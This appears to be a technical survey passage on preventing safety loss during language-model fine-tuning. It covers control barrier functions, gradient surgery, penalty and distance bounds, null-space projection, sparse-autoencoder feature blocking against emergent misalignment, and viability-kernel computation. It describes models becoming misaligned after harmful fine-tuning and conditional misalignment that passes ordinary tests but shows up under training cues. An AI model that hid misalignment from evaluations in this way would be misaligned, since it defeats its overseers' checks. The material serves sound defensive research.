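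For example, a linear model that outputs θ·x might be trained to raise its output on a single example, x₁ = (1, 0.1), by 1. Gradient descent changes θ by (0.990, 0.099), a multiple of x₁, which also raises the output on an unrelated input, x₂ = (0, 1), by 0.099. A smaller learning rate reaches the same point more slowly. Changing θ by (1, 0) would fit the example equally well and leave the output on x₂ unchanged, but that update is slightly larger. Keeping the parameters close to their starting values therefore does not prevent spillover to other inputs.

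Awasthi and colleagues found the same pattern in linear models and small neural networks with 80-dimensional inputs. Penalising movement made the updates much shorter, but large overlap still produced large spillover. They did not test language models.

Their bound is probably uninformative about refusal. It uses the direction in the tangent space that affects other outputs least, so it weakens as the number of examples grows. If safety depended on only eight directions, a tangent space with more than eight dimensions would contain a direction that left safety unchanged, and both γₒᵥ and the bound would be zero. A hundred training answers span far more than eight dimensions. The low-rank sensitivity that Springer and colleagues rely on therefore removes the guarantee of spillover, though actual spillover could still be large.

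The theorem also concerns the size of a change rather than its sign. Near the boundary of K, it implies motion across the level sets of the outputs, but that motion could be outwards or inwards.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These accounts can all be partly right, but they make different predictions.

| Account | Direction of motion near the boundary of K | Result that would count against it |
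|---|---|---|
| Curvature (Springer and colleagues) | Parallel to the boundary at first, then turning outwards | Safety loss grows like t² from the start |
| Reversion (*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*) | Outwards, towards the state that early training produced | Movement is just as closely aligned with another model's history |
| Elasticity (Ji and colleagues) | Towards pretrained behaviour, more strongly after more pretraining | Harmless data takes a model away from its pretrained behaviour |
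| Rebound (Huang and colleagues) | Outwards if the aligned answers are narrow enough and the data does not counteract the rebound | Varying the refusals makes no difference |
| Spillover (Awasthi and colleagues) | Across the boundary if the task and safety share directions, but either way | Large overlap produces little change in safety answers |

Measuring how the safety loss grows in the first few steps would directly test for curvature. On a log-log plot of the loss against time, first-order overlap gives a slope of 2 and the quartic law a slope of 4. The attack success rate is too coarse for this, so the test would need the KL divergence on safety prompts. Mini-batch noise would complicate the result, because it causes a random walk that adds a loss proportional to t. In the two-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and gradient noise of standard deviation 0.1 along s, the noise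 would add 0.001 to the loss by t = 0.2, over five times the loss from curvature. Averaging the parameters over many runs with different data orders would reduce the noise.

One could test reversion against the other accounts by training two models to nearly the same safety behaviour by different routes, then fine-tuning both on the same harmless data. One model might see refusals throughout pretraining and the other only afterwards. The two should drift in different directions if the reversion hypothesis is right. If Huang and colleagues are right, models with similar distributions of answers and similar patterns of influence between examples should rebound similarly.

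History affects a model's trajectory only through its present state, however. Two models with identical weights and optimiser averages will follow the same trajectory on the same batches, even if one was pretrained for a year and the other was copied from a file. A direction defined by early training can predict where a model will go only because the weights still reflect that training. θ and the optimiser's memory are therefore still enough for a viability analysis, though knowing the history may help to find the parts of the boundary where the velocity points outwards.

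## Update rules that hold training inside the safe set

A trajectory can leave the safe set K only where its velocity points outwards. A trainer who can measure the safety margin h and its gradient can correct the velocity before the model reaches the boundary.

### Control barrier functions

Nagumo's condition restricts the velocity only on the boundary of K. A control barrier function is a safety margin for which the controller can always satisfy a condition that applies throughout K:

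dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 0.5, a margin of 2 may shrink at a rate of up to 1, and a margin of 0.2 at a rate of up to 0.1. A margin of zero may not shrink at all.

This keeps the system in K because the derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which is never negative. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so the margin h stays positive if it starts positive.

### The safe gradient flow

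Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, turn this condition into a training rule. Let f be the task loss. At each point, their safe gradient flow takes the velocity ξ that is nearest to the ordinary one, −∇f, among those that respect the barrier:

minimise ½‖ξ + ∇f‖² subject to ∇h·ξ ≥ −αh.

If −∇f already satisfies the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise the nearest permitted velocity lies on the plane ∇h·ξ = −αh, and the shortest way to that plane is along ∇h. So ξ = −∇f + μ∇h for some positive μ, and substituting this into the equation of the plane gives

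μ = (∇h·∇f − αh)/‖∇h‖².

Suppose −∇f = (1, 0), ∇h = (−1, 1), h = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The ordinary velocity would reduce the margin at a rate of 1, but the condition allows a rate of only αh = 0.1. Then μ = (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 and ξ = (1, 0) + 0.45 × (−1, 1) = (0.55, 0.45), which reduces the margin at the allowed rate. On the boundary, where h = 0, ξ would be (0.5, 0.5), parallel to the boundary. With a margin of 2 or more, there would be no correction.

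The task loss still falls, though more slowly. When the correction is active, df/dt = −‖ξ‖² − αμh, which is −0.55 here instead of −1. The flow stops only where the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum hold. The model may not have learned the task at such a point, so the rule keeps a model in K but does not guarantee that it reaches the target.

In the two-parameter example of the previous section, where training on the task slowly lowers a safety parameter s, ordinary gradient flow left K at about t = 0.58. The safe gradient flow slows the decline of s near the edge of K and does not restrict the task parameter, so the model learns the task without leaving K.

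To prove invariance, Allibhoy and Cortés use the inequality and also assume that f and h have locally Lipschitz gradients and that ∇h is not zero on the boundary. With several margins, one direction must increase all those currently at zero. These assumptions make the velocity locally Lipschitz on an open set around K, so exactly one trajectory starts from each point.

The choice of h therefore matters even when K stays the same. Both h = θ and h = θ³ define the safe set θ ≥ 0, but the gradient of θ³ vanishes at the boundary. The barrier condition there becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every update satisfies, including those that leave the safe set.

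### Finite steps and noisy gradients

Suppose the gradient of h changes at a rate of at most M per unit of distance. After a step of size η along ξ, the new margin is at least

(1 − ηα)h − ½Mη²‖ξ‖².

With η = 0.1 and M = 1, the step in the example leaves a margin of at least 0.1875. If the margin before the step had been 0.002, the lower bound would be −0.0006, and the step might end outside K. The trainer has to stop short of the boundary by an amount that depends on η and M. In preliminary numerical experiments, Allibhoy and Cortés found that the largest usable step shrank to zero as α grew.

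Noise in the estimate of ∇h can cause a larger violation of the condition than step size does. Suppose a mini-batch gives ∇h as (−0.5, 1) when the true gradient is (−1, 1). The rule then returns (0.84, 0.32), which reduces the true margin at a rate of 0.52, five times what the condition allows.

Adam causes a different problem because it rescales each coordinate separately. If it halved the second coordinate of the safe velocity (0.55, 0.45), the margin would fall at a rate of 0.325 instead of 0.1. To keep the guarantee, a trainer would have to apply the correction to Adam's update after the rescaling and momentum.

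### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

In September 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab applied this rule to language models. Their safety data are 5,000 prompts with safe answers. They allow the fine-tuned model's loss to exceed the aligned model's by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of these examples. They limit this proportion rather than the average increase because the average can be low even when some examples fail.

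A proportion changes in jumps, so they replace it with a ramp. If Δᵢ is the increase in loss on example i, the margin is

h = 0.05 − average of max(1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1), 0).

Every example that exceeds the limit contributes at least 1 to the average, so h ≥ 0 implies the 5% requirement. At these settings, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δᵢ, 0), so the constraint is that the average increase, counting decreases as zero, is at most 0.005. This is much stricter than the 5% requirement. If 1% of the examples rose by 1 and the rest did not change, the model would meet the requirement but violate the constraint. The constraint is also still a limit on an average, although improvements on easy examples cannot offset increases on others.

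The method keeps the form of the safe gradient flow but loses its guarantee for several reasons. The ramp has a corner, so its gradient jumps. The optimiser, AdamW, is a variant of Adam and changes the corrected direction. Entesari and Fazlyab also set α to 1/η, so the factor (1 − ηα) in the finite-step bound is zero, which leaves no margin for curvature. Each step uses only ten safety examples. If exactly 5% of all examples exceed the limit, 60% of such batches contain none of them, and the other 40% give an estimated violation rate of at least 10%.

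It still works well. The table shows Qwen-3.5-4B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 95% of them school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 5% harmful.

| Method | Harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.0% | 66.5% |
| SaLoRA | 46.9% | 68.3% |
| SafeGrad | 41.5% | 62.3% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 38.6% | 39.5% |
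| AsFT | 36.7% | 15.3% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.4% | 14.7% |

The best choice depends on where the developer puts the boundary of K. With a limit of 40% harmful answers, the constrained method is the most accurate method that qualifies. With a limit of 42%, SafeGrad also qualifies and is 23 points more accurate. When half the data was harmful, SafeGrad's rate of harmful answers rose to 49.5%, while the constrained method kept its rate near the aligned model's level but was less accurate.

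The settings mattered less than the theory suggests. In a test on the sentiment task SST-2, Entesari and Fazlyab lowered the permitted increase from 0.1 to zero. The aligned model then starts outside the safe set, with h = −0.95, and the rule has to move it inside. Harm was 32.3%, compared with 32.0% at the usual setting. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning, because the safety gradient needs its own pass through the model.

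### Gradient surgery

SafeGrad, which Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, introduced, is a stricter relative of the barrier rule. At every step it computes the gradient u of the task loss and the gradient a of a safety loss. If u·a is negative, reducing the task loss would raise the safety loss, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

u′ = u − (u·a/‖a‖²)a.

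It then steps along −(u′ + ρa), where ρ sets how strongly the model also trains on the safety data. With exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, the safety loss never rises. This corresponds to the barrier condition with α = 0, which allows no loss of margin even deep inside K.

The safety loss is the KL divergence from the aligned model on 100 safety prompts. Both the loss and its gradient are zero at the start, so the first step is ordinary fine-tuning. The first steps raise the divergence slightly, and the surgery then resists further increases. A strict rule that the divergence may never rise above zero would forbid any change in the model's answers to those prompts.

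Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on SST-2 with between 5% and 25% harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 35% to 54% harmful answers. SafeGrad reduced this to between 3.3% and 4.4%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Mixing the safety examples into the training data worked about as well when 5% of the examples were harmful (3.1% harmful answers), but failed when 25% were (37.5%).

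These results are less informative about harmless data. The average cosine between the two gradients was −0.16 when all the user's data was harmful but 0.02 when none was, so the gradients did not conflict on average when the data was benign. They can still conflict at individual steps. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative products between the gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps and chooses at random which of the two to correct. This avoids favouring either objective but gives up the guarantee, because a step that keeps the whole task gradient can raise the safety loss.

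Gradient surgery also requires a lot of compute. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that the overhead is often two to three times the compute of ordinary training, and proposes choosing training examples with suitable gradients beforehand. This takes less compute, but gradients change during training, so an example that did not conflict at the start may do so later.

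### The penalty bound

A trainer can also add the safety loss s to the task loss with a weight λ and follow the gradient of f + λs. Under gradient flow this sum never increases, so at any time t

f(t) + λs(t) ≤ f(0) + λs(0),

and therefore

s(t) − s(0) ≤ [f(0) − f(t)]/λ.

The safety loss can rise by at most the fall in task loss divided by λ. If the task loss falls by 1.5 and λ = 10, the safety loss rises by at most 0.15. The bound holds at every moment of training, for any shape of loss. Since the task loss of a language model cannot fall below zero, a trainer can limit the rise to at most ε by setting λ = f(0)/ε in advance, where f(0) is the initial task loss.

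The bound can be very pessimistic. In the two-parameter example, the task loss falls by about 0.5 and K allows a safety loss of 0.01, so the bound gives λ = 50, but λ = 0.1 is enough to keep the model in K. Too large a penalty also restricts the learning rate. The safety loss in this example has curvature 100, so with λ = 50 gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 0.0004. Mini-batch noise can also raise the combined loss from one step to the next, and the bound then no longer applies.

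In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues prove a related result about where training ends. If the model reaches the best possible value of the combined loss, its safety loss exceeds the ideal by a term of order 1/λ, plus terms that grow with the difference between the safety data in use and the original alignment data. These latter terms matter when a developer has not published the alignment data. In the experiments on Llama-2-7B, the answers in the alignment data came from GPT-4, and substitute data with GPT-4 answers preserved the original behaviour better than the same prompts with answers from an older model. The "safety" data was a general instruction set, so the experiments tested retained behaviour rather than refusal.

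They also bound the drop in task performance. The bound grows with λ and with the overlap between the two datasets' prompts, and is zero if the datasets share no prompts. But the proof assumes that a model can give ideal task answers on the task's prompts and ideal safe answers everywhere else, which rules out spillover between different inputs.

### Distance limits

Chen and colleagues also analyse a strategy that needs no safety data, in which the trainer keeps the parameters within a distance r of the aligned model. If the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance inside that ball, it rises by at most Lr. With L = 30 and a permitted rise of 0.15, any r up to 0.005 is safe.

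Unlike the others, this guarantee does not depend on the data, the optimiser, the noise or the step size, provided the trainer moves any point that leaves the ball back to its surface. In viability theory, the ball is an invariant set of the modified training process.

The difficulty is that nobody knows L for a real model, and L has to cover the worst direction. In the AsFT experiments, Llama-2 tolerated a movement of only 0.0099 along the harmful direction, so a ball inside K could have at most that radius, even if training never went near that direction. Chen and colleagues found that distance limits restricted learning more than safety data did. They used a penalty λ‖θ − θ*‖² instead of a hard limit, which, by the penalty bound, keeps the squared distance below the fall in task loss divided by λ.

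Their theorem on how much the model can still learn needs a correction. It guarantees that task loss falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′), where g is the initial task gradient and L′ bounds the curvature. This bound does not depend on the ball's radius, so the theorem would guarantee the same fall however small the ball. The bound holds only if a step of length ‖g‖/L′ fits inside the ball.

### Null-space projection

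A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every input x that a set of harmful prompts produces, the layer's output on those prompts does not change. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the directions in which these inputs hardly vary, builds a projection matrix Π from them once, on the aligned model, and replaces each update ΔW with ΔW·Π. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies a similar projector to low-rank adapters and initializes them in directions that matter little for safety.

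Suppose a layer has two inputs and every known harmful prompt produces x = (1, 1). A proposed change of (0.3, 0.1) to one row of W would shift the output for these prompts by 0.4. The projection turns the change into (0.1, −0.1), which leaves that output unchanged. For a new harmful prompt that produces x = (1.2, 0.8), the projected change still shifts the output by 0.04, compared with 0.44 without the projection. This shift grows in proportion to the size of the update.

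If training changes only projected matrices, and the projection is exact, the model's predictions on the known prompts stay the same. The first changed layer produces the same output as before, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on. This holds for an update of any size. The guarantee does not extend to other wordings of those prompts, or to answers whose tokens were not among the inputs used to build Π. It also becomes approximate when there are many prompts. A layer with 4,096 inputs has no exact null space left once the prompts supply 4,096 independent activation vectors, so the methods instead allow updates in directions where the activations are small but not zero.

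### Does curvature defeat projection?

Springer and colleagues argue that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends the trajectory back into them. For a fixed subspace this is wrong. Let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace M, and suppose the trainer removes the M-component of every step:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(I − P)g(θ(k)).

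Applying P to both sides gives Pθ(k+1) = Pθ(k), because P(I − P) = 0, and so P(θ(k) − θ*) = 0 for every k. Curvature turns later gradients towards M, but the projection removes that component too. Springer and colleagues' argument applies to a defence that checks only the first gradient, such as a filter on the training data.

A projected run can still lose safety for one of three reasons. The sensitive directions may rotate as the model moves. The safety loss may depend on the other directions through terms that the quadratic approximation omits, or M may have been the wrong subspace from the start.

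The two-parameter example shows that rotation can make a fixed projection worse than none. With the original safety loss, 50s², projection holds s at zero while the task parameter w goes from 0 to 1, so the safety loss stays at zero. With the modified loss from the previous section, 50(s + 0.05w²)², holding s at zero lets the safety loss rise to 0.125 as w approaches 1, and the model leaves K at about t = 0.76. Without projection, it would have stayed in K until about t = 0.93, because s would have followed the safe valley part of the way.

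Recomputing the sensitive direction at every step fixes this. With a learning rate of 0.1, the final safety loss is only about 0.0003, and the remaining error comes from following a curve in straight steps. This supports Springer and colleagues' recommendation to track the sensitive directions during training, although a fixed projection does not fail in the way they describe.

Experiments suggest that the choice of subspace is the main problem. SaLoRA projects out a fixed safety direction, but when half the data was harmful, 91.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful after SST-2, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. SaLoRA barely helped even when only 5% of the data was harmful, which a trajectory that turned back into the subspace after a period of protection would not explain. AdamW may also contribute, since its rescaling can restore some of the component that SaLoRA removed.

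In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) avoid that ambiguity by freezing parameters, which keeps them exactly fixed. They took a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, froze the individual weights that seemed most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest. They then rotated the coordinates of each weight matrix to match the activations produced by harmful prompts with refusals, and froze the most important of the new coordinates. The attack success rate is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

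| Frozen | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of individual weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of individual weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of individual weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of rotated coordinates | 14.7% |

Freezing a tenth of the rotated coordinates protected the model better than freezing half of the original weights. Freezing is equally exact in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of what to freeze. This agrees with the earlier finding that lists of safety weights vary with the data used to make them.

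### Blocking internal features

A trainer can restrict the model's internal activations instead of its weights. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this in *BLOCK-EM* to prevent emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They looked for features that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reverse it when weakened in a misaligned copy. They kept twenty, all in layer 20 of 32.

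During fine-tuning, a penalty applies only when one of these features moves past its value in the original model in the harmful direction. The training data consisted of bad advice, so the fine-tuning was not benign. A run counted as a success if the model learned to give the bad advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

Ordinary training on bad financial advice raised misalignment on unrelated questions from 0% to 40%. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The same twenty features also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six of them, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by 93%, raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and reduced performance on the training task by about 4%.

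Those runs lasted one epoch. When training continued for several more, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- The features might have changed their meaning. The autoencoder continued to reconstruct the activations well, which makes this less likely.
- Later layers might have learned to get around the constraint. Misalignment also returned with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so their adaptation was not necessary.
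- The model might have found other features at or before layer 20. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's while the model wrote its answers removed the misalignment. A new search also found further features that could control it, and penalising these along with the first twenty kept misalignment lower.

The third explanation fits best. In terms of the projection argument, the blocked set covered too few of the directions that lead out of K. A short run could not show this because the blocked directions were the ones that training used first.

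This result also bears on a theorem in Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They studied models trained on problems the models generate themselves, and found that refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% in 500 steps. Their defence penalises changes in a safety circuit of fewer than 2% of the model's features. According to the theorem, if the penalty term is at most ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C√ε for some constant C. This bound can hold only if refusal depends on nothing outside the circuit. Two models can have identical circuit features and still give different answers because later weights differ. Liu and colleagues test the circuit's influence by experiment, but tests on the original model cannot rule out routes that later training creates.

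### Defences against emergent misalignment compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025; ICML 2026) compared several defences that a fine-tuning provider could apply. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects.

They also checked whether the defences interfered with harmless learning. One task used algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for another operation. Another used reinforcement learning to teach mathematics to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Without a defence, this training raised the model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%.

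| Defence | Misaligned answers, average of four datasets | Swapped-symbol algebra | Mathematics by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8% | 29.4% | – |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| 5% ordinary safe data | 2.2% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
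| 5% selected safe data | 1.0% | 36.1% | – |

Most of the figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the new algebra at all. It measured divergence from the original model on the training data, where the right answers were ones the original model would not give. SafeGrad measures divergence on safety prompts instead, which leaves the model free to change its answers to the task. The penalty on training data did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

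The persona vector is a direction in the model's activations associated with an evil character. Adding it during training already shifts the activations that way, so training changes the weights less in that direction. This worked well when the training answers were fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own answers with the vector added, and its accuracy fell below the starting level.

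Selected safe data gave the best overall results. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. Mixing in 5% of such data is roughly equivalent to a penalty with λ = 0.05. At that λ, the penalty bound allows the safety loss to rise by 30 if the task loss falls by 1.5, so it gives no protection. The method's success therefore depends on how the model generalises from the added examples, which the bound does not account for.

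Low rates on a fixed set of questions may also overstate what a defence achieves. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation prompts, which ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model does not adopt it in general, can leave a model that passes ordinary tests but fails when the same questions contain cues from its training data. Later fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same result. If the prompts that define K contain no such cues, an update rule can hold the model inside the measured set while it is already outside the intended one.

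## Computing a viability kernel for a large model

The discrete version of the braking car had 55 states, few enough to check one by one. A continuous system has infinitely many, so a computer must approximate. In 1994 Patrick Saint-Pierre published the standard method, the viability kernel algorithm, which replaces the state space with a grid and removes, in rounds, the grid points from which the system cannot stay within its constraints.

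### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

Let x be a quantity that runs away from zero by itself while a controller pushes back with limited strength:

x′ = x + u, with −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5 and K = [−1, 1].

The viability kernel is [−0.5, 0.5]. At x = 0.5, the strongest correction is just enough to hold x still, and above 0.5, x grows whatever the controller does.

We can find this set numerically with a grid of spacing 0.25, which puts nine points in K, and a time step of 0.5. One Euler step takes x to a value between 1.5x − 0.25 and 1.5x + 0.25, depending on u. In each round, the algorithm removes every grid point from which one step cannot reach any remaining grid point.

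- Round 1: from x = 1, the next state is between 1.25 and 1.75, which is outside K. The algorithm removes 1 and, by symmetry, −1.
- Round 2: from 0.75, the next state is between 0.875 and 1.375. The only grid point of K in that range was 1, so 0.75 and −0.75 go too.
- Round 3: from 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1, which includes 0.5 itself. Nothing more goes, and the five points from −0.5 to 0.5 remain.

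This example suits a grid unusually well because every state in the kernel can stay where it is. A car moving at 1 m/s, by contrast, travels 0.3 metres in a time step of 0.3 seconds, so on a one-metre grid it lands between points and the algorithm would remove a safe state. Saint-Pierre therefore enlarges each range of next states to cover the gaps in the grid and the error from the time step.

Widening the ranges can make the algorithm keep points outside the viability kernel. If we widen the ranges in the example by half a grid spacing, 0.125, the range from 0.75 begins at 0.75, so the algorithm wrongly keeps that point. With a spacing of 0.05, the largest point it keeps is 0.55, which is much closer to the kernel's true boundary. Reducing only the time step increases the error, and with a spacing of 0.25 and a time step of 0.1, the algorithm removes nothing. The error here is half the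 spacing divided by the time step, so the spacing has to shrink faster than the time step.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the result as an outer approximation, which generally includes some points that are not in the kernel. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* notes that the computed set lies inside the kernel of the enlarged dynamics, but not necessarily inside the true kernel. Including points outside the true kernel is a problem for safety because, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out, the algorithm may classify unsafe states as safe at any finite resolution. That paper proposes a method whose safe set is an inner approximation at every resolution.

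### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

Saint-Pierre's algorithm gives a yes or no for each state. The Hamilton-Jacobi approach computes how much safety margin the best controller can preserve:

V(x, T) = max over controls of min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(x(t)).

V(x, T) is the lowest margin along the trajectory from x up to time T, under the controls that keep this minimum as high as possible. A state can stay in K until time T exactly when V(x, T) ≥ 0, so the boundary of the T-viability kernel is the level set V = 0. As T grows, the region V ≥ 0 shrinks to the viability kernel.

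V starts from V(x, 0) = h(x) and satisfies

∂V/∂T = min(0, max over u of ∇V·f(x, u)).

The product ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. If some control keeps V from falling, lengthening the horizon does not lower V. Otherwise, V falls as the horizon lengthens, at the slowest rate the controls allow.

In the example, take h = 1 − |x|. For |x| ≤ 0.5 the controller can hold x still, so V = 1 − |x| for every T. For x above 0.5 the best control is u = −0.5, which gives

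V = 0.5 − (x − 0.5)eᵀ.

At x = 0.6, V is 0.23 for T = 1 and −0.24 for T = 2, so the state can stay in K for one unit of time but not for two. The level set V = 0 is at x = 0.68 for T = 1 and at x = 0.525 for T = 3.

In discrete time the equation becomes

Vₙ₊₁(x) = min(h(x), max over u of Vₙ(f(x, u))).

If one keeps only the sign of V, this is the rule that removes doomed states round by round. Conversely, Aubin and Frankowska (1995) show in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* that the points on or above the graph of an optimal-control value function form the viability kernel of an auxiliary system. Saint-Pierre's algorithm can therefore compute value functions too.

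An engineer who has V can run any controller for the task and switch to a backup controller when V gets close to zero. Massiani and colleagues point out that such a value function does not depend on the task. This would be very useful for fine-tuning, since one calculation would serve every later dataset within the permitted range.

### The cost of a grid

With 100 points per axis, a grid has 10⁶ cells in three dimensions and 10¹² in six, which takes a terabyte at one byte per cell. For a model with eight billion parameters, and one axis per parameter, the number of cells is a 1 followed by 16 billion zeros. Even with two points per axis, the number has 2.4 billion digits. LoRA doesn't help much: for a rank-16 update to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, at 100 points per axis, the number of cells has more than 262,000 digits. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues say in *Lagrangian methods for approximating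 the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* that grid methods are in practice infeasible for systems with more than three or four state variables.

Each cell also takes a lot of computation. The car's margin takes a few multiplications, whereas a language model's margin requires generating and judging hundreds of answers. At one minute per cell, a three-dimensional slice of parameter space with 100 points per axis would take nearly two years on one machine. Even then the algorithm could not run, because a training step from a point in the slice almost always ends outside it, where there are no cells.

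These figures rule out computing the kernel on a grid, but not finding it by other means. For example, if the trainer may stop at any time, the kernel is the whole constraint set K and needs no computation.

### Inner approximations

A developer who wants a guarantee for one model needs only a viable subset of K that contains the model, not the whole kernel. An approximation that lies inside the kernel may leave out some models that can be kept safe, but it won't give a false guarantee.

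Maidens and colleagues compute such subsets without a grid. Let Reach(S) be the set of states from which some control leads into S in one step. Then the states that can stay in K for n + 1 steps are

Kₙ₊₁ = K ∩ Reach(Kₙ).

Maidens and colleagues store each set as a geometric shape, such as an ellipsoid, instead of a list of points, and compute how the dynamics transform it. In continuous time, they first shrink K by ρM on every side, where ρ is the time step and M is the greatest possible speed, so that the state cannot leave K and return between two checks. In the one-variable example, the greatest speed in K is 1.5, so a time step of 0.1 removes 0.15 from each end.

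The method was applied to a six-dimensional model of how children's bodies process the anaesthetic propofol and to a 20-dimensional model of heat conduction. Approximations using polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, were accurate but became infeasible above four dimensions. Those using ellipsoids scaled better but were less accurate. An earlier method based on simulated annealing, a randomised search, had reached ten dimensions but took 22 minutes for each point on the kernel's boundary.

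The formula for Kₙ₊₁ holds for any dynamics, but the algorithms need linear dynamics and convex constraints. Fine-tuning guarantees neither, because gradient descent is linear only if the loss is quadratic, and the safe set need not be convex. In the earlier toy model with margin h = 1 − θ₁θ₂, for example, the point halfway between the safe models (3, 0) and (0, 3) has a margin of −1.25. An ellipsoid in eight billion dimensions would also take 3.2 × 10¹⁹ numbers to describe. A box takes only two numbers per parameter, which is why interval certificates for neural networks use boxes.

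A polynomial can also describe the boundary. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) reviews methods that fit one by sum-of-squares optimisation when the dynamics and constraints are polynomial. A fourth-degree polynomial in 100 variables has 4.6 million coefficients, and raising the degree does not always reduce the error.

### Learning a kernel from failures

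Roboticists often have no accurate model of their robot, so they estimate the kernel from experience. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines the safety of a state as the quantity of actions that keep the system in the kernel. Its example is a spaceship hovering over the ground, with five states, the fifth of which is a crash. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing, so the kernel is {1, 2, 3}. State 3 has a safety of 1 because only one action there avoids an eventual crash.

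The learner tries an action and records the estimated safety of the next state as the action's value. If the system fails, the value is zero. Only failures have a known value, since every other update relies on the learner's current estimates. Heim and colleagues prove that the values of doomed actions converge to zero under unlimited random sampling. To recover the values of safe actions too, the learner must start with optimistic estimates, which make it more likely to fail. Their practical algorithm tries only actions that it rates as probably safe. It fails much less often, but it is no longer guaranteed to converge, and it isn't guaranteed to stay safe while it learns.

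Eisele and colleagues move most of the failures into simulation. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics and trains a safety filter inside it, and the filter has to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. On a cart balancing a pole and a simulated walker, this cut failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. The filter also yields an estimate of the exit time. It earns 1 for each safe step and pays 1/(1 − γ) on failure, where γ is the discount factor. If its expected discounted total is Q, the expected time to failure is at least

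log_γ[(1 − Q(1 − γ))/2].

With γ = 0.99 and Q = 50, that is about 138 steps. The bound holds for the exact Q in the learned model, so errors in the estimate of Q or in the model can make it wrong for the real system.

The need for failures is a smaller problem in fine-tuning than in robotics. A robot that falls may break, but a developer can delete an unsafe checkpoint that nobody else has used. Coverage is a bigger problem, because ten thousand fine-tuning runs would give only ten thousand curves in a space of billions of dimensions, and a function fitted to them would have to extrapolate almost everywhere. It might predict well for models and datasets like those in the sample, but its predictions would not be guaranteed to hold for a dataset someone chooses later.

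### Behavioural scores in place of parameters

One shortcut is to describe a model by a few test scores, such as its refusal rate, truthfulness and accuracy on ordinary tasks. With three scores, a grid of a million cells is enough. The developer can estimate the dynamics by recording how fine-tuning changes the scores.

For this to work, the scores must determine their own future. Let s(θ) be the scores and f(θ, u) the model after an update with training choices u. The reduction is exact only if

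s(θ) = s(θ̃) implies s(f(θ, u)) = s(f(θ̃, u))

for every pair of models θ and θ̃ and every permitted u. Otherwise a cell of the grid contains models with different futures, and no single next state is right for all of them.

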